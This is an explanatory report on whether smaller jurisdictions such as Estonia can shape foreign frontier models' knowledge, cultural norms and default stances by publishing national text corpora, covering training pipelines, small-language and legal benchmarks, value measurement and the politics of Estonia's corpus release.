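# Can smaller jurisdictions steer foreign frontier models' values by publishing data?

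## What would it mean to steer a foreign model's values by publishing data?

In early 2025, Estonia's government offered the American company Meta a national collection of nearly four billion Estonian words to train its AI models on. According to ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*, Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, explained the offer by telling the public broadcaster that Estonian can survive only if AI systems understand the language and Estonian culture.

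Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the strongest ones. *Speaking in Code* (Noor and Kanitroj, 2025) cites a count by AI Singapore, a developer of South-East Asian models, which found that 73 per cent of existing language models came from those two countries and that 95 per cent of all models learned mainly from English, alone or together with Arabic, Chinese or Japanese. Some governments with no such company at home publish text, hoping that foreign models will learn their language, law and customs.

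A smaller jurisdiction here means a country, region or self-governing territory that hosts no developer of frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) and has little market or regulatory power over one. Lack of leverage matters more than a small population, though the two often go together. Estonia, for example, has 1.3 million people, and the director of the Institute of the Estonian Language pointed out in ERR News' *EKI* that Meta's AI budget for a single year, $60 billion, is almost three times the Estonian state budget. Estonia shares in the power of the European Union, whose AI Act makes developers publish summaries of their training data, but alone it can hardly set terms for a company of Meta's size.

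### From web page to answer

Building a model starts with collecting text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the technical report that came with that model in June 2026, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text that other models generated. A crawler, a program that moves between web pages and copies them, gathers the web text. In its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) commits to respecting paywalls, passwords and robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers where they may go. Its crawler should therefore not collect a law gazette behind a login. Developers then filter the text. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes filters for quality and safety and a step that removes duplicates. A government can do the most at the collection stage, where it can put text online, license it generously, let crawlers in or hand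 over a file, but it has no control over the filters.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, turns the text into a model. The model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence about Estonian law is correct or whether that law is still in force, and the model learns frequent patterns better than rare ones. The developer also chooses the data mixture, meaning the share of training that each source, language or subject receives, and an outside government has no say in that choice.

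A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example questions and answers and through preference training, in which people or another model judge which of several answers is better. Developers apply their own rules at this stage, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority when several conflict. Pretraining data can also shape behaviour, and OpenAI counts its composition among the things it changed to make GPT-6 Astra behave as intended. Governments can offer material for post-training too, though foreign developers decide whether to use it. According to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the Institute of the Estonian Language told an advisory board in June 2026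 that Estonia should secure good data for both pretraining and post-training.

When a company deploys a model, it adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user writes and that the company can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by rewriting its chatbot's system prompt and left the training fix for later models. A ministry that builds its own service on a foreign model can write such instructions itself, but it does not control the system prompt of the chatbot its citizens use at home. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, which limits what a government could ask it to add.

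The last stage, retrieval, happens while the model is answering, when it looks up documents through web search or a connected database. A government can influence this stage without any training run by keeping accurate, current pages where a search will find them.

### Three things people call values

A government that wants to change a model's "values" might want to change its knowledge, its norm awareness or its default stance. Knowledge is the model's ability to describe a place's law, history and customs correctly. Norm awareness is its ability to describe what people there expect or approve of. Default stance is the set of positions its answers favour when nobody has specified whose standards to apply. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between facts about a culture and the principles by which people judge and justify what they do.

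One example is parental leave in Estonia, a civil-law country, where the rules come from statutes more than from court precedents. A mother has the right to 100 calendar days of maternity leave and a father to 30 days of paternity leave, according to the working-life portal Tooelu.ee, and parental leave can last until the child is three. The Estonian Social Insurance Board puts the shared parental benefit at 475 days. The mother of a ten-month-old might ask a chatbot when she should go back to work.

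The model may get the rule wrong. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that from 2026 the government lowers the ceiling on the benefit from three times the average wage to twice, so a model that learned mostly from older text would overstate what a well-paid mother receives. Good answers about other countries' leave laws would be weak evidence that it knows Estonia's. *Place Matters* (2025) argues that family, employment and tenancy law vary at national and often local borders, and that competence in one place is no guide to competence in another.

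The model may also state the rule correctly but misjudge people's attitudes. Suppose she asks whether her colleagues will resent her staying at home until the child's third birthday. The answer isn't in any statute. Suppose also that most Estonians wouldn't mind. If the model predicts resentment, its norm awareness has failed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models make societies look more alike than they are.

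The remaining failure is harder to spot because the model can recite the 475 days and, when she asks directly, correctly predicts the colleagues' reaction. But when she asks only for advice, its advice is to return within a few months and negotiate the terms with her manager. That would be sensible in the United States, where the Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees twelve weeks of unpaid leave. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models answer real users' questions, counts an answer as a failure if it falls back on American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question points to a country.

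There is decent evidence that this last failure is separate from ignorance. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as when the tax year ends, without naming a country. In the eleven languages other than English, 50 per cent of responses gave the American answer. Overlap between countries would account for 26 per cent (Indonesia, like the United States, sets the drinking age at 21), which leaves a surplus of 24 points. This is less serious than it sounds, because the most common pattern, at 17.5 per cent of responses, was a correct local answer with the American one added. The American answer replaced the local one altogether in 6.5 per cent. The questions also cover only facts, so the results show which country a model assumes but not what it favours on a moral question.

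*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the mother's case because it tested advice. The study built 9,261 everyday scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries and gave them to three open-weight models, which anyone may download. When the country was named, the models picked the locally documented behaviour from two options 76 to 87 per cent of the time, but their free-form advice matched it only 58 to 75 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on the two-option test, so the format explains part of that gap. When the country was not named, the advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country shrank that lead to between 7 and 9 points, so the models already had much of the local knowledge, and one added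 sentence brought it out. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models answered better when an English question named the culture than when the local language was the only hint. The three models in *The Culture Within* are small compared with a frontier model, which may affect the size of these gaps.

The measured strength of the default depends on how much freedom a test gives the model in answering. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models short prompts on topics like unemployment insurance, again without naming a country. When told to give only one answer, the models applied US rules in 74.5 per cent of their English-language replies. Without that instruction, the American models applied US rules in about 29 per cent of their English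 replies and otherwise mostly compared countries or kept to generalities. Ceron and colleagues put real questions in English to three commercial models and found an unwarranted American default in roughly 9 per cent of answers. The rate is probably towards the high end of that range when someone wants a plain recommendation about her job.

Fluency is also separate from the rest, though easily mistaken for it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers 13 places and some 80 models, concludes that when a model does worse in a local language, the cause is often weak command of the language, even though the model has most of the cultural knowledge. A national corpus might well improve the model's fluency without changing its default stance. The Estonian AI entrepreneur Indrek Seppo warns in Estonian World's *Estonia’s AI gamble* that unless the country also opens up its cultural heritage, "our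 children may speak Estonian with AI, but with an American mindset".

### Publishing, building, bargaining

Publishing a corpus, a large collection of text prepared for research or training, is the cheapest of the three levers available to a smaller jurisdiction. The state releases the text and hopes that developers train on it. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) puts Estonia's spending on language resources at close to €1 million a year and Slovakia's on its national corpus at about €30,000. In *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language*, Nisu and Vare (2026), both of the Institute of the Estonian Language, call for the state to treat such data as a strategic national resource.

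A government can also train or adapt a sovereign model, one that it or a national institution directs, and so decide the data mixture and post-training itself. Noor and Kanitroj report that South-East Asian languages made up 13 per cent of the training data for Singapore's SEA-LION, against less than 0.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Most developers in the region adapt someone else's model because pretraining one from scratch costs too much, and they inherit its defaults.

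Negotiating means asking a developer to adapt its global model to the country. The developer still decides what can change. For example, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows such localisation to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts.

Estonia is trying all three. Pakosta argued in *Tehisaru võimekuse arendamisest eesti keele ja kultuuri alal*, a set of slides for a public petition site, that training budgets run to billions and that cooperation is the country's only option. The slides also schedule further work on a language model suited to Estonian language and culture. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students.

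### What publishing needs in order to work

Published text steers a model only if it changes the model's behavior in the direction the publisher wanted. Better Estonian in next year's models would not prove this, since the models might have improved anyway. Five things have to go right for text on the government's website to influence the mother's answer.

1. The developer collects the text. An open licence permits this but obliges nobody to do it.
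2. The filters keep it. Law may be awkward material here, because successive versions of an act differ by a few words, and a step that removes near-duplicates could keep the version with the old benefit ceiling.
3. The data mixture gives it weight. Only about 8 per cent of the tokens in the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 were multilingual text in languages other than English, a figure that Wang and Suresh cite, and every other language had to share it.
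4. The model learns the intended thing. From a pile of statutes it might pick up the style of Estonian legal drafting and still get the 475 days wrong. For values the difficulty goes deeper. A model that has learned that Estonians approve of long leave has gained a fact about Estonians, and it need not favour long leave when it gives advice.
5. Nothing later overrides it. Post-training and the system prompt both come afterwards, and both belong to the developer. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and the American surplus was larger afterwards in every model family.

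The probabilities of the five conditions multiply. To take an invented figure, if each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real odds surely differ between conditions, and for the fourth they depend on whether the aim is knowledge, norm awareness or default stance. Of the five, a government controls only part of the first.

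Retrieval can get round the first four, since a search can find the Social Insurance Board's page whether or not any developer trained on it. The fifth remains, because the same post-trained model uses the page to write its advice. When Ceron and colleagues ran their questions with web search on instead of off, the rate of unwarranted American defaults rose from 9.13 per cent to 13.13 per cent, although it fell for one of the three models, Google's Gemini.

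## How well do current models know small countries' laws, languages and customs?

A national corpus can only add what a model lacks, so its likely effect depends on what models already know. In 2026 that varies widely. The best models match fluent speakers on some tests of very small languages, but they still cite laws that do not exist. Researchers also have no dependable way to measure which country's values a model favours.

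### Language

Scottish Gaelic ranks 104th in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and OpenAI's list of 59 supported languages for ChatGPT includes no Celtic language. ChatGPT answers in Gaelic anyway. To find out how good such unofficial Gaelic is, Devine, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *GaelEval*, gave 19 models 120 grammar questions, each a sentence with a gap and several possible fillings, and put the same questions to 30 fluent speakers. They also had GPT-5.2 write a quiz of 1,087 questions about Gaelic culture from the transcripts of a podcast for learners. Some of the results, in per cent correct:

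| | Grammar (Gaelic instructions) | Culture (in Gaelic) | Culture (in English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Fluent speakers | 78.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 69.2 | 85.3 | 88.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.2 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 45.0 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro outscored the Gaelic speakers on textbook grammar. The seven advanced speakers in the sample, most of whom learned Gaelic as adults, also outscored the twelve native speakers, by 82.6 to 70.9 per cent. A model can get relative clauses right and still make mistakes in small talk. On the ten items about questions and tags (phrases like "isn't it?"), the speakers scored 85 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 50 and GPT-5 30.

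The culture scores are probably too high, since models tend to do well on quizzes written by a model. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy was almost ten points lower in Gaelic than in English, so the models could answer some questions in English that they got wrong in Gaelic. More Gaelic text might close that gap without teaching them anything new about Gaelic culture.

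Devine and colleagues suspect that Google's lead comes partly from Gaelic data it accumulated through Google Translate, which has supported the language since 2016. If they are right, text in a small language does help models learn it, but in this case the developer gathered the text for its own product.

Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the body responsible for developing Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched a public leaderboard on 2 June that ranks AI models on Irish. A project page at University College Cork lists five tests, one of which draws on the Leaving Certificate, the Irish school-leaving examination. According to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Google models held the top three places on 30 June, with Gemini 3 Flash first. Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 entered the top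 five, and GPT-5 fell from second to sixth as the new models passed it.

Údarás na Gaeltachta concludes that the gains a larger model makes in English need not carry over to Irish. Metric AI Lab's *ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026) found the same in Armenian, where Gemini 3 Flash came first, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. These results are a good reason not to choose a model for a small language by its English scores. They are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because Google may also have trained Flash and Pro differently, and in Gaelic GPT-5 Mini scored 47.5 per cent against the full GPT-5's 69.2.

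Sources disagree on how close models come to matching humans in Irish. Údarás na Gaeltachta describes them as performing at levels comparable to humans. In *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), a grammar test, people averaged 90.1 per cent, while GPT-5, the best model, scored 73.5 and the open-weight models did little better than guessing. GLM 5.2's position suggests that open-weight models have caught up considerably since then. One study of Irish grammar covers only the official standard, and results are likely to be poorer for the dialects of Kerry, Conamara and Ulster, according to an article from the broadcaster RTÉ.

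### Newer versions are sometimes worse

In 2025 Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, was still building its translation service on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company found the older model better at Icelandic than the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus. Miðeind added dictionary lookup and a grammar corrector and entered the system in that year's main machine-translation contest. It came third from English into Icelandic, behind a human translator and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude 4 without these additions finished somewhere between eighth and tenth. Miðeind has since switched to Gemini.

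Newer models sometimes do worse than older ones in small languages. Údarás na Gaeltachta reports that Claude 3.7 seemed weaker than Claude 3.5 on many Irish tasks, and in Devine and colleagues' Gaelic table, GPT-5.2 trails GPT-5 by 26 points in grammar. Devine and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, so part of that gap may come from differences in how much reasoning the defaults allow, rather than from the models' knowledge of Gaelic. A ministry using GPT-5.2 at its defaults would still get the worse answers.

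These reversals make it hard for a government to tell whether its corpus worked. If Iceland had released a large corpus shortly before Claude 4 and then compared the new model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have concluded that publishing did harm. Developers change the data mixture, model size and post-training between versions, and one country's text is a tiny part of those changes. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the corpus and one without it, and only the developer can run that test for a frontier model.

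### Faulty tests

Many scores for small languages come from machine-translated English benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a paper for the language-resources conference LREC, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked how this translation affects the benchmarks. Three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

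The sample from HellaSwag-IS, a machine-translated test of common sense, contained no valid items. In the translated version of MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, fewer than one in ten items were valid. The correct answer to one reading question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text gave *kalkúnn*, the bird. In a science question, Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson. Another question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

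The reviewers knew which benchmarks were machine-made, agreed poorly with one another on three of them, and did not test whether the flaws change the ranking of models. The ranking may not change, since every model faces the same bad questions, but the flaws do undermine claims about how good a model is at Icelandic. In a mid-2025 snapshot of Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, the leading model scored 94 out of 100 on a translated American school science test, in which the reviewers considered only 55 per cent of the items valid. The same model scored 53 on questions about Icelandic culture and history, which people had checked. Some of the gap comes from the format, since only the science test is multiple choice.

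AI judges can also be unreliable. In *Qomhrá* (2025), a project to build an Irish-English model, Irish speakers preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's Irish to that of other commercial models, but the AI judges disagreed.

Publishing a test also makes it a less reliable measure of what models know. Devine and colleagues are keeping their Gaelic questions offline because crawlers would otherwise add them to training data, and a high score might then only mean that a model had memorised the answers. A state that publishes its school and bar examinations to teach foreign models can no longer rely on those examinations to measure what the models have learned.

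### Law

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects 7,537 questions in German and English from 340 law examinations at the University of Zurich. Three AI models grade each long written answer against the professor's solution, and the lowest grade counts. In a check on 50 answers, about seven times out of ten this grade was closer to the view of two legal experts than a third expert's grade was.

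GPT-5 led on written answers with 70.2 points out of 100, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55.4, another case of a newer version doing worse than an older one. On multiple-choice questions with sixteen options, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each answered just over 52 per cent correctly, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Scores depend heavily on the number of options. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 per cent with four options to 36 per cent with 32. A headline like "AI passes the bar exam" therefore means little unless readers know the format of the questions.

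Models did worse on Swiss law than on international law, and worse in German than in English. The German and English questions come from different examinations, so it is unclear how much of the second gap is due to language and how much to law. The examinations were also on the university's public website, and some models may have trained on them, which would inflate their scores.

Colombia is not a small country, but it has no frontier developer and little influence over one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions written by law students and the project's legal team and checked by specialists. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent of the four-option questions correctly. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, which measures agreement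 with an expert's reference answer rather than the share of answers that were right. About half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or one that does not exist.

A layperson would struggle to notice the inaccurate answers, because the answers that addressed the question best tended to be less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.46). Courts are already exposed to such errors. In a survey of 3,152 employees of the Colombian judiciary, roughly one in three had used an AI system. Multiple-choice tests ranked the models in almost the same order as written answers did (a rank correlation of 0.94), so a ministry could use a cheap multiple-choice test to choose a model. It should not use one to decide whether to trust the model's advice.

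Some fields of law seem easier for models than others. In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on questions from the Japanese bar examination and found that they generally did better on the constitution than on the civil or penal code. One possible reason is that constitutions share ideas and attract commentary abroad, whereas the details of a civil code interest mainly the people who live under it. The rule behind the Estonian mother's 475 days of benefit is also mainly of local interest.

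In her case the most worrying error would be an answer about Estonian law that included a foreign rule, such as employment at will, the common-law idea that an employer may dismiss staff without giving a reason. Evidence of such mistakes in legal advice is still largely anecdotal. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax guidance based on US rules, and a guide to British employment disputes which warns that chatbots bring in another country's law and miss tribunal deadlines. *CrossLex* (2026) tests for this problem. It gives the model one set of facts and asks it to match Chinese, Californian and German law to the outcome each would produce. A model that treated Californian law as universal would get the German outcome wrong.

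The language of a question gives models some indication of which country's rules to apply. When Wang and Suresh forced a single answer to questions in Chinese, 53.3 per cent of the replies applied Chinese rules, so the language influenced the models' choice of country. This helps Estonian users more than Colombian ones, because Estonian points to only one country and Spanish to any of about twenty places. But language is an unreliable guide, since Mor-Lan and colleagues got American answers in eleven other languages.

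Researchers are only beginning to test models on smaller legal systems. Among 41 legal benchmarks published between 2018 and 2026, Manrique and colleagues count six from Latin America, all of them Brazilian. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) adds 16,493 multiple-choice questions and 117 bar-examination essays for Taiwan, whose civil-law system does not fit the common-law tests in English. Published scores are very hard to find for legal systems the size of Estonia's or Iceland's. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) measures how well models handle tasks in the Estonian language. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025) tests summaries of legal texts given to the model, so it does not measure how much Icelandic law the model knows unaided. Models probably don't know Icelandic law better than Swiss law, since far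 less text discusses it. Law is probably the area where a national corpus could help most.

### Customs and values

Researchers usually measure a model's values with questions from opinion surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart cover family, religion, work and politics, with representative samples in 92 countries. Researchers put each question to the model many times and record how often it gives each answer. If 80 per cent of Danes and 50 per cent of Americans approve of something, and the model gives the approving answer 55 per cent of the time, it is 25 points from Denmark and 5 from the United States on that question. Repeating this over many questions shows which country the model's answers resemble most.

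Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used a variant of this method to test whether a model that gets better at a language also gets closer to its speakers' values. They asked six models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten or so random people on a topic, without naming a country. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for or against. They then correlated the level of support across topics with the results of real surveys. A perfect match would score 1, and the best scores were around 0.4.

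For Google's Gemma models, better language skill went with a closer match in values in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, it did so only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse as skill improved. Five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch values when they wrote in Dutch, three favoured American values in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The models are old (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and Gemma 2), and six are too few to establish a general rule, but the study refutes the assumption that better language skill automatically brings a closer match in values.

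A subtler difficulty is that imagining what ten people would reply means predicting other people's answers, which is closer to norm awareness than to default stance.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring models' default stance. It asked two American and two Chinese models whether they themselves agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site. For example, the American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", and the Chinese ones did not. The study then scored the answers on Hofstede's dimensions, six scales for comparing national cultures, one of which measures acceptance of hierarchy. Each pair of models leaned the same way as its home population, and switching between English and Chinese made little difference.

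If that holds generally, Estonians have a choice between two foreign sets of values, whatever language they write in. But the comparison used only the statements on which the two groups answered differently, so the contrast looks larger than it would across all 281 statements. Models from the same four families also assigned each answer to one end of a scale, although human checkers mostly agreed with the assignments.

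Multiple-choice surveys have worse problems. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which reordering the answer options shifted a model's apparent alignment. Rystrøm and colleagues found similar instability without answer options. Repeated samples from their human survey data correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent than that when asked about the same topics in different words. Consistency was also a better predictor than language skill of how well a model matched a population. Some of the apparent cultural distance may therefore be noise.

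Countries also resemble one another more than a ranking suggests. In the same study, most pairs of countries correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that matched the United States would therefore also be fairly close to Denmark, and whether it was labelled "American" or "Danish" would depend on the few topics where the two populations differ, such as abortion. A single score for the whole survey can also hide how a model answers on the topic a government cares about. If Estonia wants to know how models answer questions about long parental leave, a score that reflects their closeness to Estonia on religion and the environment won't show it.

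The most serious objection to testing models with survey questions is that people don't use chatbots this way. A mother asks a chatbot when she should go back to work, not how strongly it agrees that a small child suffers if its mother has a job. A survey also forces the model to choose an answer, which can exaggerate a leaning, as Wang and Suresh's single-answer instruction did, or hide one. The models that Arif and colleagues tested did better when given two options than when giving open-ended advice, so a survey might have missed a bias that users would still encounter.

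Reading free answers avoids this but is slow, so researchers usually have another model do it. Shahid had Claude score 280 conversations about the Middle East with GPT-4 and Falcon3, a much smaller model from Abu Dhabi, for habits such as treating Western ideas as the neutral standard. In 87.9 per cent of the GPT-4 conversations, Claude found a disclaimer about generalising followed by the same generalisation, which a questionnaire would not have caught. No independent human scored the conversations, so the figure may partly reflect how Claude defines Western bias.

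## Does published text reach the training data, and how much weight does it get?

Even on subjects that models know little about, such as small countries' law, new text helps only if a developer trains on it. Estonia released its national corpus in a well-documented attempt to get developers to train on it.

### The Estonian release

In February 2025 Estonia's justice ministry announced that Meta was the second developer of language models to gain access to the Estonian National Corpus, a collection of nearly four billion words that the Institute of the Estonian Language manages. By the evening of the announcement, the ministry had retitled its press release to refer only to Meta's interest. It also told the newspaper *Postimees* that it had made no separate deal with the company, according to ERR News.

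Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, then told the public broadcaster that Meta's access was subject to the same conditions as everyone else's and that the state had no mechanism for selling the data. He said the institute and the ministry had spent years trying to get Meta to take the text, ERR News reports. Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism* quotes him as saying that efforts to persuade large developers began in 2020 and adding, "So far, without success".

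Most of the text was already public. Tanel Alumäe, head of the language technology laboratory at Tallinn University of Technology, said so in TalTech's *The capabilities of large language models have left linguists astounded* (2025), and Indrek Seppo told Estonian World that the data had been free for years. Minister Pakosta's slides for the petition site give the licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit the source. The slides also list Meta as having received the whole corpus, including a fiction section for research purposes. Meta may therefore have got more than the public download, but that doesn't mean it trained on the corpus.

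The announcement caused a political row. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said that material from the media and various archives should not be given away "lightly and for free", according to ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free*. An adviser at the culture ministry compared the idea to Donald Trump's demand for Ukraine's minerals. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, supported opening the corpus once the government had settled the copyright and privacy questions. Critics worried mainly about newspapers and the public broadcaster's archive, which they distinguished from a mere collection of words. The two overlap, since Tavast put the media's share of the corpus at about 60 per cent.

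That spring three publishers, Postimees Group, Õhtuleht Kirjastus and Delfi Meedia, told the National Library to exclude their texts from general data mining. Many of their newspapers then disappeared from the library's public website, ERR News reported in *Major media houses restrict access to their content in Estonia's Digar archive*. Earlier, the ministry's own survey had found that publishers blocked only particular companies, as when Postimees Group blocked Russia's Yandex. The timing suggests that the row contributed to the ban, although Õhtuleht's editor said only that the paper wanted others to respect its terms of use. The campaign to open up Estonian text may therefore have led publishers to restrict some of it.

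No frontier developer has publicly confirmed training on the corpus. *Advancing Language Resources*, a November 2025 slide deck by Aedmaa and Uiboaed, names Meta and the French developer Mistral AI as partners in their institute's data work but does not mention any training run. The clearest confirmed use is in a local model, TartuNLP's Estonian adaptation of Llama 3.1. Its description, *llama-estllm-prototype-0825*, lists the corpus among the training texts.

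Foreign models have certainly been trained on Estonian from other sources. Tavast believes the big developers have probably processed far more Estonian than the corpus contains. Much of the corpus also comes from the web. The catalogue entry for the 2023 edition, *Eesti keele ühendkorpus 2023 (annoteerimata) Estonian National Corpus 2023 (prevert)*, lists five web crawls made between 2013 and 2023, along with Wikipedia, literature and academic writing. A developer that downloaded the whole file and removed the text it already had might be left with a small fraction of the four billion words.

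### Text that developers may not copy, or cannot find

European copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research and heritage institutions may copy works they can lawfully access, and publishers cannot refuse. Others, including companies, may mine text on the open web unless the owner has opted out, for instance in robots.txt. The Estonian publishers' ban therefore applies to Meta but not to research institutions and libraries with lawful access.

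It is less clear whether the linguist may pass the results on to Meta. Nisu and Eessalu (2025), in *Keeleandmed*, list this among the institute's unsolved problems, along with who counts as a research institution. Nisu and Vare add that Estonia has no case law on the research exception, which covers only the making of copies. They take some comfort from a German court ruling that allowed the non-profit LAION to build a dataset for training image models, partly because LAION gave the dataset away free. That ruling doesn't settle whether a public institute may give novels it copied for research to a commercial company.

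Estonia is preparing amendments that would allow AI training on all public text whose owners have not opted out, according to Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik in *Small Languages, Big Models*. Lithuania is more cautious and shares its language data mainly with projects that serve the state.

The restricted material is large by Estonian standards. In *Keeleandmete olulisus keeletehnoloogia lahenduste arendamises*, a talk at a European workshop, Sirts (2025) estimated that newspapers and magazines could supply another billion words and books up to a trillion. She warned that both figures were very rough, and the one for books looks far too high. Her own slides list about 100,000 Estonian printed works since 1990 and 90,000 words for an average novel, which makes nine billion words. Even that would nearly double the roughly ten billion she counts as available now.

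Getting it would take agreements. Alumäe reports in *Tehisaru ja keeleandmed* that negotiations with Postimees Group could bring in 320 million more words and that the public broadcaster wants money. Norway chose to pay its newspapers. Some legally available text is still hard to reach. The National Library of Estonia considers its 526-million-token *Public corpus* too big to put online and asks people to request it by email, so crawlers won't collect it.

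Legal texts should reach the training data more easily, because Estonian statutes and court decisions are free of copyright, as Nisu and Vare point out. They also warn that a corpus of only such texts would teach language technology to write like an official. That is a fair objection if the aim is good Estonian, but a government that mainly wants chatbots to describe the parental benefit correctly might accept stiff prose.

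In common-law countries, where much of the law is in judgments, free legal databases often keep crawlers out. The Australian database AustLII and its British and Irish counterpart BAILII block crawlers from their case law, largely to stop people from finding litigants by name through search engines. Canada's CanLII forbids bulk downloading and in November 2024 sued the start-up Caseway, alleging that it copied the database. The UK National Archives, which has published judgments since 2022, lets people reuse them under its Open Justice Licence but requires a separate, free application for computational analysis. British statutes, by contrast, are under an open licence that allows almost any use. Model developers may therefore find the text of a British act much easier to obtain than the judgments that interpret it.

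These restrictions protect people who did not choose to have their divorce or dismissal published. A smaller common-law jurisdiction that wants models to learn its case law could anonymise the judgments first, but that costs money, and careless anonymisation would permanently expose the parties once a model had learned their names.

### What happens to a page after collection

Suppose robots.txt allows a crawler to access Estonia's Family Benefits Act in the state gazette, and the crawler copies the page. Three kinds of program then determine whether the act stays in the training data.

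A language detector looks at letter patterns and labels the page. Estonian is distinctive enough that a long statute should be labelled correctly. Detectors make more mistakes with short pages and closely related languages, so a text in Võro, a language of southern Estonia, might be labelled as Estonian or dropped. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) had speakers check samples from 205 collections of web text in particular languages and found at least 15 with no usable text. A label such as "Estonian, five billion tokens" is therefore weak evidence of how much usable Estonian a collection contains until someone has read a sample.

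Next come quality filters, which developers have often designed for English web pages and then adapted. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter for DeepMind's Gopher that kept a page only if it contained at least two of eight common English words, such as "the" and "with". Applied unchanged, it would delete almost everything written in Estonian. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers can solve this problem by setting the thresholds separately for each language, as it does for more than a thousand. Whether frontier developers take as much care is unknown.

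The layout of statutes creates another problem. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues describe how they built Google's English dataset C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020). They removed every line that did not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, which is a sensible way to get rid of menus and buttons. But in an act, the line that introduces a list of conditions usually ends in a colon, and every condition except the last ends in a semicolon. The same rule would delete all those lines and keep only the last condition, without the text that explains what it is a condition for.

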